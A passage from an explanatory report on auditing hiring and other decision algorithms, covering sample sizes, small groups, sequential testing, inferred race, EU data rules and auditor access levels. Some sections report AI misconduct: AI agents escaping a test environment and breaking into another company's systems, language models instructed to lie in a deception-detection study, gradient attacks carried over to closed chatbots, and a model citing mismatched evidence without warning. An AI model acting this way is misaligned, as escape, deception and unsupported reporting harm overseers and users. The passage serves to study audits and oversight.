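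The required sample size depends heavily on the selection rates and the null hypothesis. If the tool selected only 25% of group B, about 95 applicants per group would be enough. If it selected 5% of group A and 3.5% of group B, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the auditor would need about 16,000 applicants per group because so few are selected. Showing that rates of 50% and 35% differ, rather than that their ratio is below 0.8, takes only about 130 applicants per group. However, testing for any difference can count against a lawful tool. With several thousand applicants, an auditor would almost certainly find a statistically significant difference between 50% and 45%, although a tool with those rates satisfies the four-fifths rule.

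A regulator can avoid some of this by asking for a range instead of a verdict. In the earlier example, the tool selected 300 of 600 applicants from group A and 140 of 400 from group B. The 90% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from 0.61 to just under 0.80, so the auditor can narrowly report a violation. If the tool had selected 25 of 50 and 18 of 50, the interval would be 0.49 to 1.06. An honest auditor would then report that the result was inconclusive, which a pass mark that allows only "pass" and "fail" doesn't permit.

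Small employers could combine several years of records, provided the tool hasn't changed. A regulator could also accept more false alarms. With 50 applicants per group, raising the accepted false alarm rate from 5% to 20% raises the chance of detection from 14% to 39%. A test with that many false alarms would be a poor basis for a fine, but a reasonable way to choose which employers to examine more closely.

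### Small groups and many comparisons

Even a large sample can include too few people from a small group. Suppose group A is so big that the auditor knows its selection rate almost exactly. To detect a ratio of 0.70 with 80% power, the auditor still needs about 560 people in group B. If group B makes up 2% of applicants, that means about 28,000 applicants in all. Groups defined by both race and sex are even smaller, and a gap can exist in one of them without appearing for race or sex alone, as in the earlier example of Black women.

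New York's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found in *Auditing the Audits* that this frequently removed Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants from the published ratios. There is a statistical case for not reporting a ratio based on six people, but a minimum number of people would be a better cut-off than a percentage, since 1.9% of a million applicants is 19,000 people, enough for a test. The auditor could still publish the raw counts for smaller groups, so that a regulator could add them up across employers.

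Testing many groups creates the opposite danger, that the auditor finds a violation by chance where none exists. If a tool sits exactly on the legal limit for each of 20 groups, and the auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the tests, so each uses 0.25%. Detecting the violation in our example would then take about 2,060 applicants per group instead of 960.

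Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer a less wasteful approach. They distinguish between certifying that a system performs adequately for certain groups and flagging groups for which it performs badly. Because they regard a false certificate as the more serious mistake, they limit the chance of falsely certifying even one group. For flags, they limit only the expected share that are false, for example to 10%.

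To certify a system, an auditor can use the bootstrap. A computer repeatedly samples the audit data at random, with replacement, and recomputes every group's result each time. The variation in these results across all groups at once gives the auditor a margin of error. The method accounts for overlap between groups (young women are also women), which Bonferroni's correction ignores. It requires only the system's predictions and the true outcomes for people whose records the developer didn't use in training.

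Cherian and Candès applied this to COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, using records on 6,781 people and roughly 50 groups defined by race, sex and age. They flagged groups in which the tool had labelled non-reoffenders high-risk at a rate more than 5 percentage points above the average. These included nearly every group of people under 25. Among Black defendants, they traced the problem to the younger ones, which a comparison of races alone would have missed. They could also certify that a high-risk label was right at least 1.87 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which supports the company's defence on precision. But they also found that the label was right less often than average for women, and young white women in particular.

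Even with better statistical methods, an audit needs enough data. In one simulation, the method certified 15% of the groups that qualified when the audit had 100 records, and 71% when it had 1,600. The guarantees are also exact only for large samples. In another simulation, with 100 records, the chance of issuing any false certificate was 14.5%, above the intended limit of 10%.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) considers how small groups affect a developer's incentives. It proposes building fairness metrics from hypothesis tests, and its experiments suggest that such metrics encourage developers to gather more data. Presuming non-compliance has a similar effect, and under both approaches the uncertainty remains for extremely small groups.

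### Testing the same tool again and again

Monthly audits leave a tool unchecked for less time than yearly ones, but they are more likely to raise a false alarm. If an auditor runs a separate 5% test each month on a tool that is exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 46%. According to Cen and Alur, the problem gets worse when the number of audits isn't known in advance, or when the result of one audit determines whether there is another. An auditor who checks the data as they come in and stops once they look bad enough also raises the chance of a false alarm.

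*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method that lets the auditor check the data as often as they like. An imaginary sceptic starts with one dollar and bets that the tool is unfair. In a simplified version, the sceptic takes one applicant from each group at a time and stakes 30% of their money on each pair. The money grows by 30% if the tool selects the applicant from group A and rejects the one from group B, shrinks by 30% if it does the reverse, and stays the same if it treats both alike.

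When the two selection rates are equal, gains and losses are equally likely, and the sceptic can't expect to make money however long the game lasts. Ville's inequality then caps the chance that one dollar ever grows to 20 dollars at 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore report a violation as soon as the sceptic has 20 dollars and keep the risk of a false alarm at or below 5% over the tool's whole life. If the true rates are 50% and 35%, the sceptic's money grows by about 2.3% per pair on average and reaches 20 dollars after about 130 pairs.

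That version tests whether the rates are equal. To allow a gap of a given size, Chugg and colleagues subtract it from the payoff, and an auditor could adapt the bet to the four-fifths rule in a similar way. The sceptic would then need about 940 pairs, close to the 960 applicants per group that the ordinary test needs. If the violation is worse than expected, with rates of 50% and 25% for example, the auditor could stop after about 100 pairs instead of waiting for a sample fixed in advance. These figures assume the sceptic knows the best stake. In practice the method adjusts the stake as results arrive, which takes somewhat more pairs.

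Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Without correction, the ordinary tests raised far more false alarms than the set limit allowed. Correcting them kept false alarms within the limit but made them slower to find real violations. The betting method also stayed within the limit, and was nearly always the fastest at a given false alarm rate. It still worked when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, but it isn't guaranteed to detect a temporary gap.

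An auditor who follows many groups over many months faces both problems. Statisticians can merge several such tests into one valid test, but *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) reports that they lacked explicit limits on how long a merged test takes on average to find a violation. Without such limits, a regulator can't easily tell how quickly monitoring would catch a bad tool.

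### When nobody recorded the group

Everything so far assumes that the auditor knows each applicant's group. But many applicants don't state their race or sex, and some organisations never ask. US lenders, for example, generally aren't allowed to collect data on race from people applying for credit cards or car loans.

Suppose the tool has selected 350 of 1,000 known applicants from group B, and there are 300 more applicants whose group is unknown. Group A's selection rate is 50%. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far such gaps in the data could move a published ratio. If all 300 unlabelled people belong to group B and the tool rejected them all, group B's selection rate is 350 out of 1,300, or 27%. If all 300 belong to group B and the tool selected them all, the rate is 650 out of 1,300, or 50%. In general, with x unlabelled applicants:

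selected/(known applicants + x) ≤ group's selection rate ≤ (selected + x)/(known applicants + x)

Dividing by group A's 50% puts the impact ratio between 0.54 and 1.00. The reported figure of 0.70 is therefore consistent with equal selection rates or with a much larger disparity. Much less missing data is enough to put the verdict in doubt. With 84 unlabelled applicants, the true ratio could reach 0.8. If the tool had instead selected 450 of the 1,000, for a reported ratio of 0.90, the true ratio could be below 0.8 with 126 unlabelled applicants.

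An auditor can often narrow the range a little, because the employer knows whom the tool selected even when it doesn't know their group. Say the tool selected 120 of the 300 unlabelled people, everyone belongs to either A or B, and group A also has 1,000 known applicants. In the worst case for group B, all 180 rejected people belong to B and all 120 selected people belong to A. Group B's rate is then 350 out of 1,180 and group A's is 620 out of 1,120, a ratio of 0.54. Reversing those assignments gives the best case, a ratio of 0.99. The extra information rules out the most extreme selection rates for group B, but group A's rate is now uncertain too, so the range is hardly narrower.

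These are extreme cases, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. When they applied their formula to New York's published audits, most of which lacked race or sex for some applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the applicants with missing data were split among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. That assumption is milder, but the records can't confirm it, and people who expect discrimination may be the least willing to state their race.

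Including ten times as many applicants wouldn't narrow the range of 0.54 to 1.00 if the same share were unlabelled. It would only make the endpoints more precise. Instead, the auditor could contact a random sample of the unlabelled people and ask for the missing labels. If most of them answered, the auditor would be left with an ordinary sampling error, which they could calculate and reduce.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

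Another approach is to estimate each person's race. The best-known method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname and an address with census figures. Suppose one person in five in the country belongs to group B, so the odds that someone belongs to it are 1 to 4. A certain surname is twice as common in group B as elsewhere, and members of group B are three times as likely as others to live in a certain neighbourhood. For a person with that surname and address, the odds become 1/4 × 2 × 3 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

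The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG estimates in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers. Critics objected that the method exaggerates disparities. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explained why it often does.

Their example has two neighbourhoods with 100 loan applicants each. The rich one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The lender approves everybody in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An analyst who doesn't know anyone's race assigns each applicant to the majority group of their neighbourhood, and so finds that the lender approved all of group A and none of group B, a gap of 100 points. The estimate is too high because the analyst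 misclassified exactly those applicants whose results were unusual for their group, the 30 in group A who were rejected and the 30 in group B who were approved.

The analyst can instead count each resident of the rich neighbourhood as 70% A and 30% B, rather than assigning each person to one group. In this example that gives the right answer, because the lender treats neighbours alike. But if the lender approves 90% of group A and 70% of group B in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% and 10% in the poor one, the true gap is 44 points. Assigning people to the majority group gives 68 points. Weighting gives 27, because it assigns both groups in a neighbourhood the same approval rate and so misses the discrimination between neighbours from different groups.

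Chen and colleagues checked both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. They inferred race from location alone, since the public data contain no names. Assigning people to groups overstated the racial gaps in approval, and weighting understated them. Raising the probability required for assignment from 50% to 90% increased the share of people left out from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. An analyst can therefore change the finding by changing this threshold, which has no legal meaning.

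Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that the difficulty is general. When race appears in one dataset and the decisions in another, and only proxies such as location connect them, the data generally can't determine the gap. They can only limit it to a range, and Kallus and colleagues show how to calculate the narrowest one. In the second lending example, the analyst knows that 84 people in the rich neighbourhood got loans and that 70 of its residents belong to group A, so between 54 and 70 of the loans there must have gone to group A. In the poor neighbourhood, with 16 loans and 30 residents from group A, the number is between 0 and 16. Group A therefore received between 54 and 86 of the 100 loans and group B received the rest, so the gap is between 8 and 72 points. The analyst can prove that group A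 did better, but not by how much. Proxies that predict race or the decision more closely would narrow the range.

### Race in the selection of taxpayers for audit

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows what researchers can learn from inferred race when they have good data and test their assumptions. The researchers studied how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, chooses whose tax returns to examine. They had records of about 148 million returns for 2014 and some 780,000 examinations. The IRS doesn't collect taxpayers' race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and small census area.

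They then calculated the gap in two ways, using the weighting method and a straight line fitted to examination rates against the probability of being Black. The second method compares the line's values at 0% and 100%. Suppose two equally large neighbourhoods are 20% and 60% Black, and the IRS examines 0.5% of returns in the first and 0.9% in the second. The line gives rates of 0.3% for non-Black taxpayers and 1.3% for Black taxpayers, a gap of 1 percentage point, while weighting gives a gap of less than 0.2 points.

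The true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS must on average examine Black people at least as often as others. Second, among people of the same race, it must on average examine those with a higher estimated probability at least as often as those with a lower one. Elzayn and colleagues give reasons to expect both. For instance, Black households have lower marriage rates, and unmarried people may face more scrutiny over which children they can claim. They also matched some of the tax records to other government data in which people had stated their race, and found support for both conditions.

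The IRS examined Black taxpayers at a rate between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points higher than everyone else's, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. Kallus and colleagues' range, which needs neither condition, couldn't show which group the IRS examined more often. So the finding depends on the two conditions, and the matched records matter as much as the 148 million returns.

Much of the gap came from people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. Among claimants, the IRS examined Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. To find out why, the researchers needed to know who had underpaid, but ordinary examinations reveal this only for the people the IRS chose to examine. They therefore simulated different selection rules on nearly 72,000 returns that the IRS had chosen at random and examined. A rule that targeted wrongly claimed credits selected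 Black claimants more often than others, as the IRS did. A rule that targeted the largest total underpayment selected them less often, because the biggest underpayments tended to come from non-Black taxpayers who hid business income. As with the health care algorithm that predicted costs, the choice of target produced much of the disparity.

### Collecting sensitive data in the European Union

New York's rules forbid auditors to use inferred race or sex in the required figures, so people who don't state theirs are left out. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data about race, ethnic origin, religion, health and certain other matters unless an exception applies, which makes even recording such data difficult. Sex and age are not on that list, so an auditor can more easily compare men with women than one ethnic group with another.

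Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A developer must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must then strictly control access to the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the permitted storage period ends, whichever comes first. It also may not transfer the data to other parties or let them access the data. Read literally, this makes it hard to show an outside auditor the records behind a bias test.

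The permission covers the developer, but in hiring the employer usually has the applicants' records and could ask them for their ethnicity. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to other kinds of AI.

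## What can an auditor establish with each kind of access?

Two auditors who apply the same metric to the same applicants may see very different things if one has only a login to the screening tool and the other works in the vendor's office with the code, the training records and the model. More access doesn't always mean more knowledge of how the tool behaves, since an auditor could read every line of the training code and still not know whether the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

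### Training data, training procedure and model structure

With the training data alone, an auditor can judge what evidence the vendor had for its predictions. If only 40 of 5,000 old applications came from group B, the vendor had little basis for predicting how people from group B would do. The auditor can also see whether the recorded outcomes are supervisors' ratings or something less subjective. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

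The data can't show what the finished model does, because the same data can produce models that behave differently. Suppose that in the old records, 500 people had warehouse experience, lived north of the river and did well, while another 500 had no experience, lived south of the river and did badly. A rule that uses only experience fits every outcome, and so does one that uses only address. Training may produce either rule or a mixture, depending on arbitrary details such as the random numbers it starts from. If an experienced person from south of the river applies, the first rule passes her and the second rejects her. Real records are messier, but a model with hundreds of inputs also has many more ways to fit them about equally well. Researchers call this underspecification or model multiplicity.

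The training procedure covers the kind of model, the target it predicts, the settings and the checks before release. An auditor who knows the procedure still can't be sure which model it produced, because the same code run on this year's records instead of last year's produces a different model. To be sure of rebuilding the model, the auditor would have to rerun the training with the same data, code, settings and random numbers. It would be easier to ask for the model itself.

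But an auditor can spot a bad target straight away from the procedure. An auditor who read that the health care algorithm predicted costs could have asked, before any patient had a score, whether cost was a fair stand-in for illness. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed, where around 2017 one of the ranking formulas gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, and the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor with the formula would have seen the fivefold weight, but would have needed data from the running system to measure its effect.

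In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues consider the training procedure the disclosure most likely to reveal trade secrets. It is therefore what a company least wants to share, and a regulator who obtains it still can't determine from it how the tool behaves.

The model's structure without its parameters shows what goes in, what comes out and how the parts connect. In a hiring system, the structure might be a program that sorts applications by job category, a separate model for each category and a threshold at the end. If the vendor says the tool ignores addresses but the structure has an input for postcode, the auditor has found a discrepancy. The auditor still doesn't know how much the postcode matters, if at all, because that depends on the missing parameters. When Twitter (now X) published the structure of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that about half of the posts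 it showed came from accounts the user didn't follow, but they couldn't tell from the structure which posts it would favour.

### Querying the finished model

With black-box access, the auditor tests the model that the employer will actually use, so any finding applies to that model rather than to another the vendor might have built from the same data. Cen and colleagues compare this to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect its components.

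An auditor of past decisions can prove only as much as last year's 1,000 applications allow, but an auditor who can query the tool could submit 100,000 applications before the employer has used it on anybody. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, see this as a distinctive opportunity, because a human decision-maker's policy often doesn't exist in a form that anyone could test beforehand. Testing the model can also be fairer to the company, because the regulator can examine what a lender chose instead of how its loans turned out. Losses depend partly on the economy, so a regulator who looks only at losses may punish a lender for bad luck.

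An auditor's findings about a hiring tool depend on which applications they submit. Suppose the tool passes 60% of people with warehouse experience and 20% of people without it, and ignores everything else. Three in four applicants from group A have experience, compared with three in eight from group B. An auditor who submits last year's applications finds selection rates of 50% and 35%, an impact ratio of 0.70. An auditor who submits pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name finds no gap. Both results are accurate, and submitting more applications of either kind wouldn't remove the difference, because the pairs test whether the tool treats otherwise identical applications alike, while last year's applications test whether it selects both groups at similar rates.

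Black-box access is least useful for finding rare failures. Suppose the tool marks down anyone who attended a particular women's college, as one applicant in 2,000 did. If the auditor submits 1,000 old applications chosen at random, there is a 61% chance that none of them mentions the college. Even if one does, a single low score among 1,000 wouldn't attract attention. An auditor who tries 3,000 random applications without seeing a certain failure can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that it happens at most about once in 1,000 applications, which could still mean a thousand failures a year for a tool that screens a million people.

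### Scores and other extra signals

Grey-box access gives the auditor more than the tool's answers, but sources differ on what it adds. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes training the model further on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs and the instructions in force but none of the model's internals, like a company that uses another firm's model. An audit contract should therefore list what the auditor will receive instead of using a label such as "grey-box".

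For the screening tool, the raw score is the most useful extra signal. An auditor who sees only "pass" or "reject" can't distinguish an applicant who scored 69 from one who scored 20. With the scores, the auditor can calculate both groups' selection rates at any threshold and might find that many people from group B fall just below 70.

Scores can also reduce the number of applicants an audit needs. With selection rates of 50% and 35%, the earlier test for any difference needed about 130 applicants in each group. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, comparing average scores needs only about 85 in each. However, this comparison shows only that the average scores differ, so the auditor has to rely on the assumption about the curves to reach a finding about selection rates.

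### Looking inside the model

White-box access lets the auditor read the parameters and follow the calculation. With a small model, this can be enough to prove how a factor affects every applicant's score, including people who haven't applied yet. If the score is 30 + 6 × years of experience − 2 × kilometres from the warehouse, an applicant who lives 10 km further away than another with the same experience scores 20 points lower. An auditor with black-box access might find the same difference in every pair of applications they tried, but couldn't rule out exceptions in others.

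Many commercial models are far too large for anyone to read like a formula. A neural network, for example, passes the input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and the largest networks have billions of parameters.

White-box access still makes it easier to search for failures. The auditor can calculate the gradient, which shows how much the output would change if each input changed slightly, and then change the inputs in the direction that pushes the output towards an error. For a model with 500 numerical inputs, a black-box auditor would need about 501 queries to estimate what a white-box auditor gets from one calculation, and a search repeats this step many times. A black-box auditor can partly make up for this by running a white-box search on an openly available model and trying the results on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that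 some of the most effective attacks on closed chatbots were found this way.

The auditor can also check what information the model holds. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adjust its answers to please conservative or liberal users. A black-box auditor can look for examples of this, while a white-box auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's internal values. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adjust its answers than a black-box search that finds no examples. An auditor could use the same method to look for traces of an applicant's sex in a hiring tool. But a better classifier might succeed where the first one failed, and finding the information doesn't show that the tool uses it.

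### Documents, logs and internal tests

Outside-the-box access covers the training data and code described above, along with design documents, logs and internal test results. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) treats an auditor's own tests as only one type of evidence alongside these materials.

An auditor needs the vendor's internal results to answer some legal questions, such as whether the vendor searched for less discriminatory alternatives and whether it knew that the tool rejected more people from group B. These results also save the auditor work. If the vendor tested for race and sex but never for age, the auditor can start with age.

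Documents show what the developers did and believed, but the model may behave differently, and an auditor who can't query it has no way to check. In 2026, autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. They could not query the main model involved, so they couldn't test how it would have acted in slightly different circumstances.

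### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, but that access to everything behind a model is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit and that auditors also need white-box and outside-the-box access.

The two papers agree on more than this suggests. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or show how to fix a fault. They also accept that auditors often need to supplement these tests with other information, while Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful.

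Cen and Alur differ from Casper and colleagues mainly because they have different audits in mind. Cen and Alur's running example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires ratios of selection rates. A selection rate is an average, so an auditor can estimate it by sampling. Once the auditor knows what the applicants are like, Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access. Casper and colleagues focus mostly on large general-purpose models and the worst they might do. They point out that an auditor can't guarantee anything about untested inputs from a finite number of queries without making further assumptions.

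If a regulator fixes the question first, much of the disagreement disappears.

| Audit question | Access that can answer it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Was group B's selection rate last year at least 80% of group A's? | Records of decisions and groups | How the tool would treat other applicants |
| Does changing the name on a CV change the result? | Black-box | Names and CVs the auditor didn't try |
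| What would the selection rates be at another threshold? | Grey-box (raw scores) | Whether the scores predict good work |
| Why did the tool reject this applicant? | White-box, though only partly for large models | Whether the reason was lawful |
| Does some rare input make the tool fail? | White-box search, if it finds one | Whether there are others |
| Did the vendor look for a less discriminatory model? | Outside-the-box | How the chosen model behaves |

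Researchers disagree about what access an auditor should get by default. Cen and Alur value a test that works on any kind of model, because a regulator can standardise it and auditors don't need to understand each vendor's design. Casper and colleagues worry that a weak test will become the norm and give the public false confidence. They note that Google, lobbying the EU over its draft AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output testing as an example.

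Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run white-box tests through an interface without giving them the parameters, which addresses the usual argument against deeper access, that secrets might leak. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock version of the model and have the company run them on the real one, or work at the company's site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Black-box access also carries a risk of leaks, because somebody could in theory reconstruct the model with enough queries. Cen and colleagues therefore suggest that a cap on queries may be appropriate, but a low cap would rule out the large samples that make black-box testing attractive.

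For a yearly check of selection rates, Cen and Alur have the better case. A regulator gains little from the parameters of every hiring tool in the city, and few regulators have the staff to study them. Casper and colleagues are right about any audit meant to show that a failure doesn't occur, although white-box methods can't yet show this for large models either. Their simplest recommendation, that every audit report should state what access the auditor had, is useful in both cases.

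### Which explanation to ask for

A regulator who can't read a complex model might allow only simple formulas, or might let companies use complex ones and ask for a simplified explanation. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies which policy works better and what the explanation should contain.

In one mathematical model, a company builds a prediction function that suits its own aims, which differ somewhat from the regulator's. The regulator can't take in the whole function, so it sees only a summary in terms of a few variables, obtained by fitting a linear formula to the function's predictions. It can restrict what that summary looks like.

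Many explanation tools pick the variables that account for most of the model's behaviour. Suppose a hiring score is 50 + 20 points for a degree − 10 points for a gap in the CV. Equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of each group have degrees, while 30% of women and 10% of men have gaps. If having a degree is unrelated to having a gap, degrees account for 86% of the variation in scores, so an explanation limited to one variable would report the degree. But women score 2 points lower on average, entirely because of the gaps. The explanation would be accurate but would omit the variable that a regulator concerned about sex discrimination needs to know about.

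Blattner and colleagues prove that the best explanation is one targeted at the difference between what the company wants and what the regulator wants. For disparate impact, the regulator should ask about the variables that best predict group membership, even if they matter little to the score overall. They also show when allowing complex models beats insisting on simple ones, at least where the company and the regulator want different predictions for the same person:

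error in summarising (company's model − regulator's ideal model) < error in summarising (regulator's ideal model)

Complex models are better for the regulator if a few variables can describe the disagreement between the two sides more accurately than they can describe the ideal model. This usually holds when the disagreement is small or simple. A ban on complex models makes sense when the disagreement is large and hard to summarise.

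The researchers tried this on about 300,000 US credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained a complex model to predict repayment from more than 500 variables, then limited it in different ways. Without limits, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority ones. A very simple model narrowed the gap by only 1 point and predicted repayment considerably worse. Limits based on a general explanation reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and limits based on a targeted explanation reduced it almost to zero, while the predictions remained good.

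The result favours complex models, but the experiment's conditions were favourable. The researchers played both lender and regulator, and their lender only wanted accurate predictions, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a lender trying to hide discrimination. They also inferred minority status from names and addresses, which introduces errors. But such an explanation needs only the inputs and the scores, so a regulator can use it without the parameters. If the regulator knows each applicant's group, it can also compare the groups' predictions directly.

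### Can data and computing power replace access?

Besides access, an auditor can ask for more data and more computing power. Goyal and colleagues measured how much access helps compared with the other two. They trained neural networks to perform an audit task and gave these artificial auditors different combinations of the three. Access ranged from the audited model's answer alone, to its raw score or probabilities, to its hidden layers (the layers between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output and working back towards the input. They measured data by the number of queries or recorded conversations, and computing power by the number of parameters in the artificial auditor. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

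The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data, with gaps of many sizes, and let the auditor make 4 to 100 queries. For auditors with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 (4 to 10 percentage points). A larger auditor cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit from more access is expected, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which an auditor can see without looking inside.

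In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by running the model on a different input and reporting that answer as the real one. The auditor had to spot the false answers. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

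With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the auditor scored about 0.50, no better than chance, however much data or computing power it had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it still holds details that later layers have lost, so the auditor can notice when those details don't match the application it submitted. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

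The third task was to detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers used recorded conversations in which a user asked whether a statement was true. A hidden instruction told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise got right. The auditor saw the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

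Here, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data made up for some of the missing access. Increasing the number of conversations from 100 to 3,000 raised AUROC by about 0.17 without hidden layers, but only 0.06 with them.

| Conversations | Hidden layers the auditor could see | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | none | 0.90 |
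| 100 | one | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | one | 0.98 |

On average, an auditor with no access to hidden layers did slightly worse than one with access to a single layer, despite having thirty times as many conversations. The results differed widely between models. From the text alone, the auditor scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access raised the score by 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral, and on Mistral more data could make up for the missing layers. A rule about access based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another.

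The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included false denials of knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, and false claims by a model about itself. On one kind, where the model chose a different answer from the one it would give under neutral conditions, the detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more conversations usually made the results on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors learned peculiarities of the training lies. An auditor who quotes the 0.99 to a regulator would badly mislead them unless the deployed model's lies are like those in training.

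Two of the three tasks used small models with five inputs and synthetic data, so their numbers shouldn't be carried over to commercial hiring tools. The results are also lower bounds, because a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources. This matters most for the false answers, because the artificial auditor judged one answer at a time, while a human auditor could compare the tool's answers with decisions that real applicants had received. But the charts show the best of the 64 runs, picked on the same data that produced the scores, which tends to inflate the scores. An auditor copying the method would also need many examples with known answers, such as the roughly 1,050 models the researchers used to train the detector of false answers.

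Still, regulators can use this approach when negotiating with vendors. If a vendor refuses to reveal its model's internals and the question is about selection rates, the regulator can ask for unlimited queries instead and lose very little. But if the regulator suspects that the vendor is falsifying answers, more answers from the same vendor are a poor substitute for access to the internals. Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. Somebody with full access would first have to measure the trade-off for each kind of audit, and a regulator could commission a research laboratory to do this.

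### Internal evidence from the wrong case

An auditor who gets internal evidence may also misuse it. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, using reports written by a language model. For each report, the model had to interpret a passage from a law or policy and cite evidence for its findings. Yoo paired each of 60 passages with ten different sets of evidence, which produced 600 reports. Some sets contained key sentences from the passage. Others contained internal evidence, meaning readable labels and summaries that software tools had produced from a second model's internal values as it processed the passage. In one set, the internal evidence came from a different passage, and the model writing the report wasn't told.

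Five reviewers helped check 240 of the reports, scoring them from 1 to 5. Reports based on the passage and internal evidence alone cited far more of that evidence than reports based on key sentences (10.1 items on average against 3.9). The two kinds were about equally correct (4.60 against 4.68), but the claims in the first were tied less closely to the text (3.25 against 4.52). Sixty reports used internal evidence from the wrong passage and still cited 9.7 items on average. Of these, 39 were mostly correct about the policy even though they relied on unrelated evidence, and only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

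The model could get the policy right because it still had access to the passage. A supervisor who checked only whether the conclusions were sensible would therefore have approved most of these reports. Reports that had both the key sentences and the correct internal evidence scored highest for usefulness, at 4.92, but they were also based on far more material.

Yoo used small models and a single report writer, and didn't test whether human auditors make the same mistake. The task was also to interpret policies, not to test a hiring tool. But a regulator could check any auditor who relies on a language model the same way, by slipping in evidence from another case and seeing whether the report cites it.

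## What can regulators demand to see?

An auditor may know which records it needs but have no right to see them. Suppose a labour inspectorate wants to know whether the screening tool disadvantages group B. The records it can demand depend on which country's law applies, whether it must first suspect a violation, and whether the employer or the vendor has them.

### Documents, data and code under the AI Act

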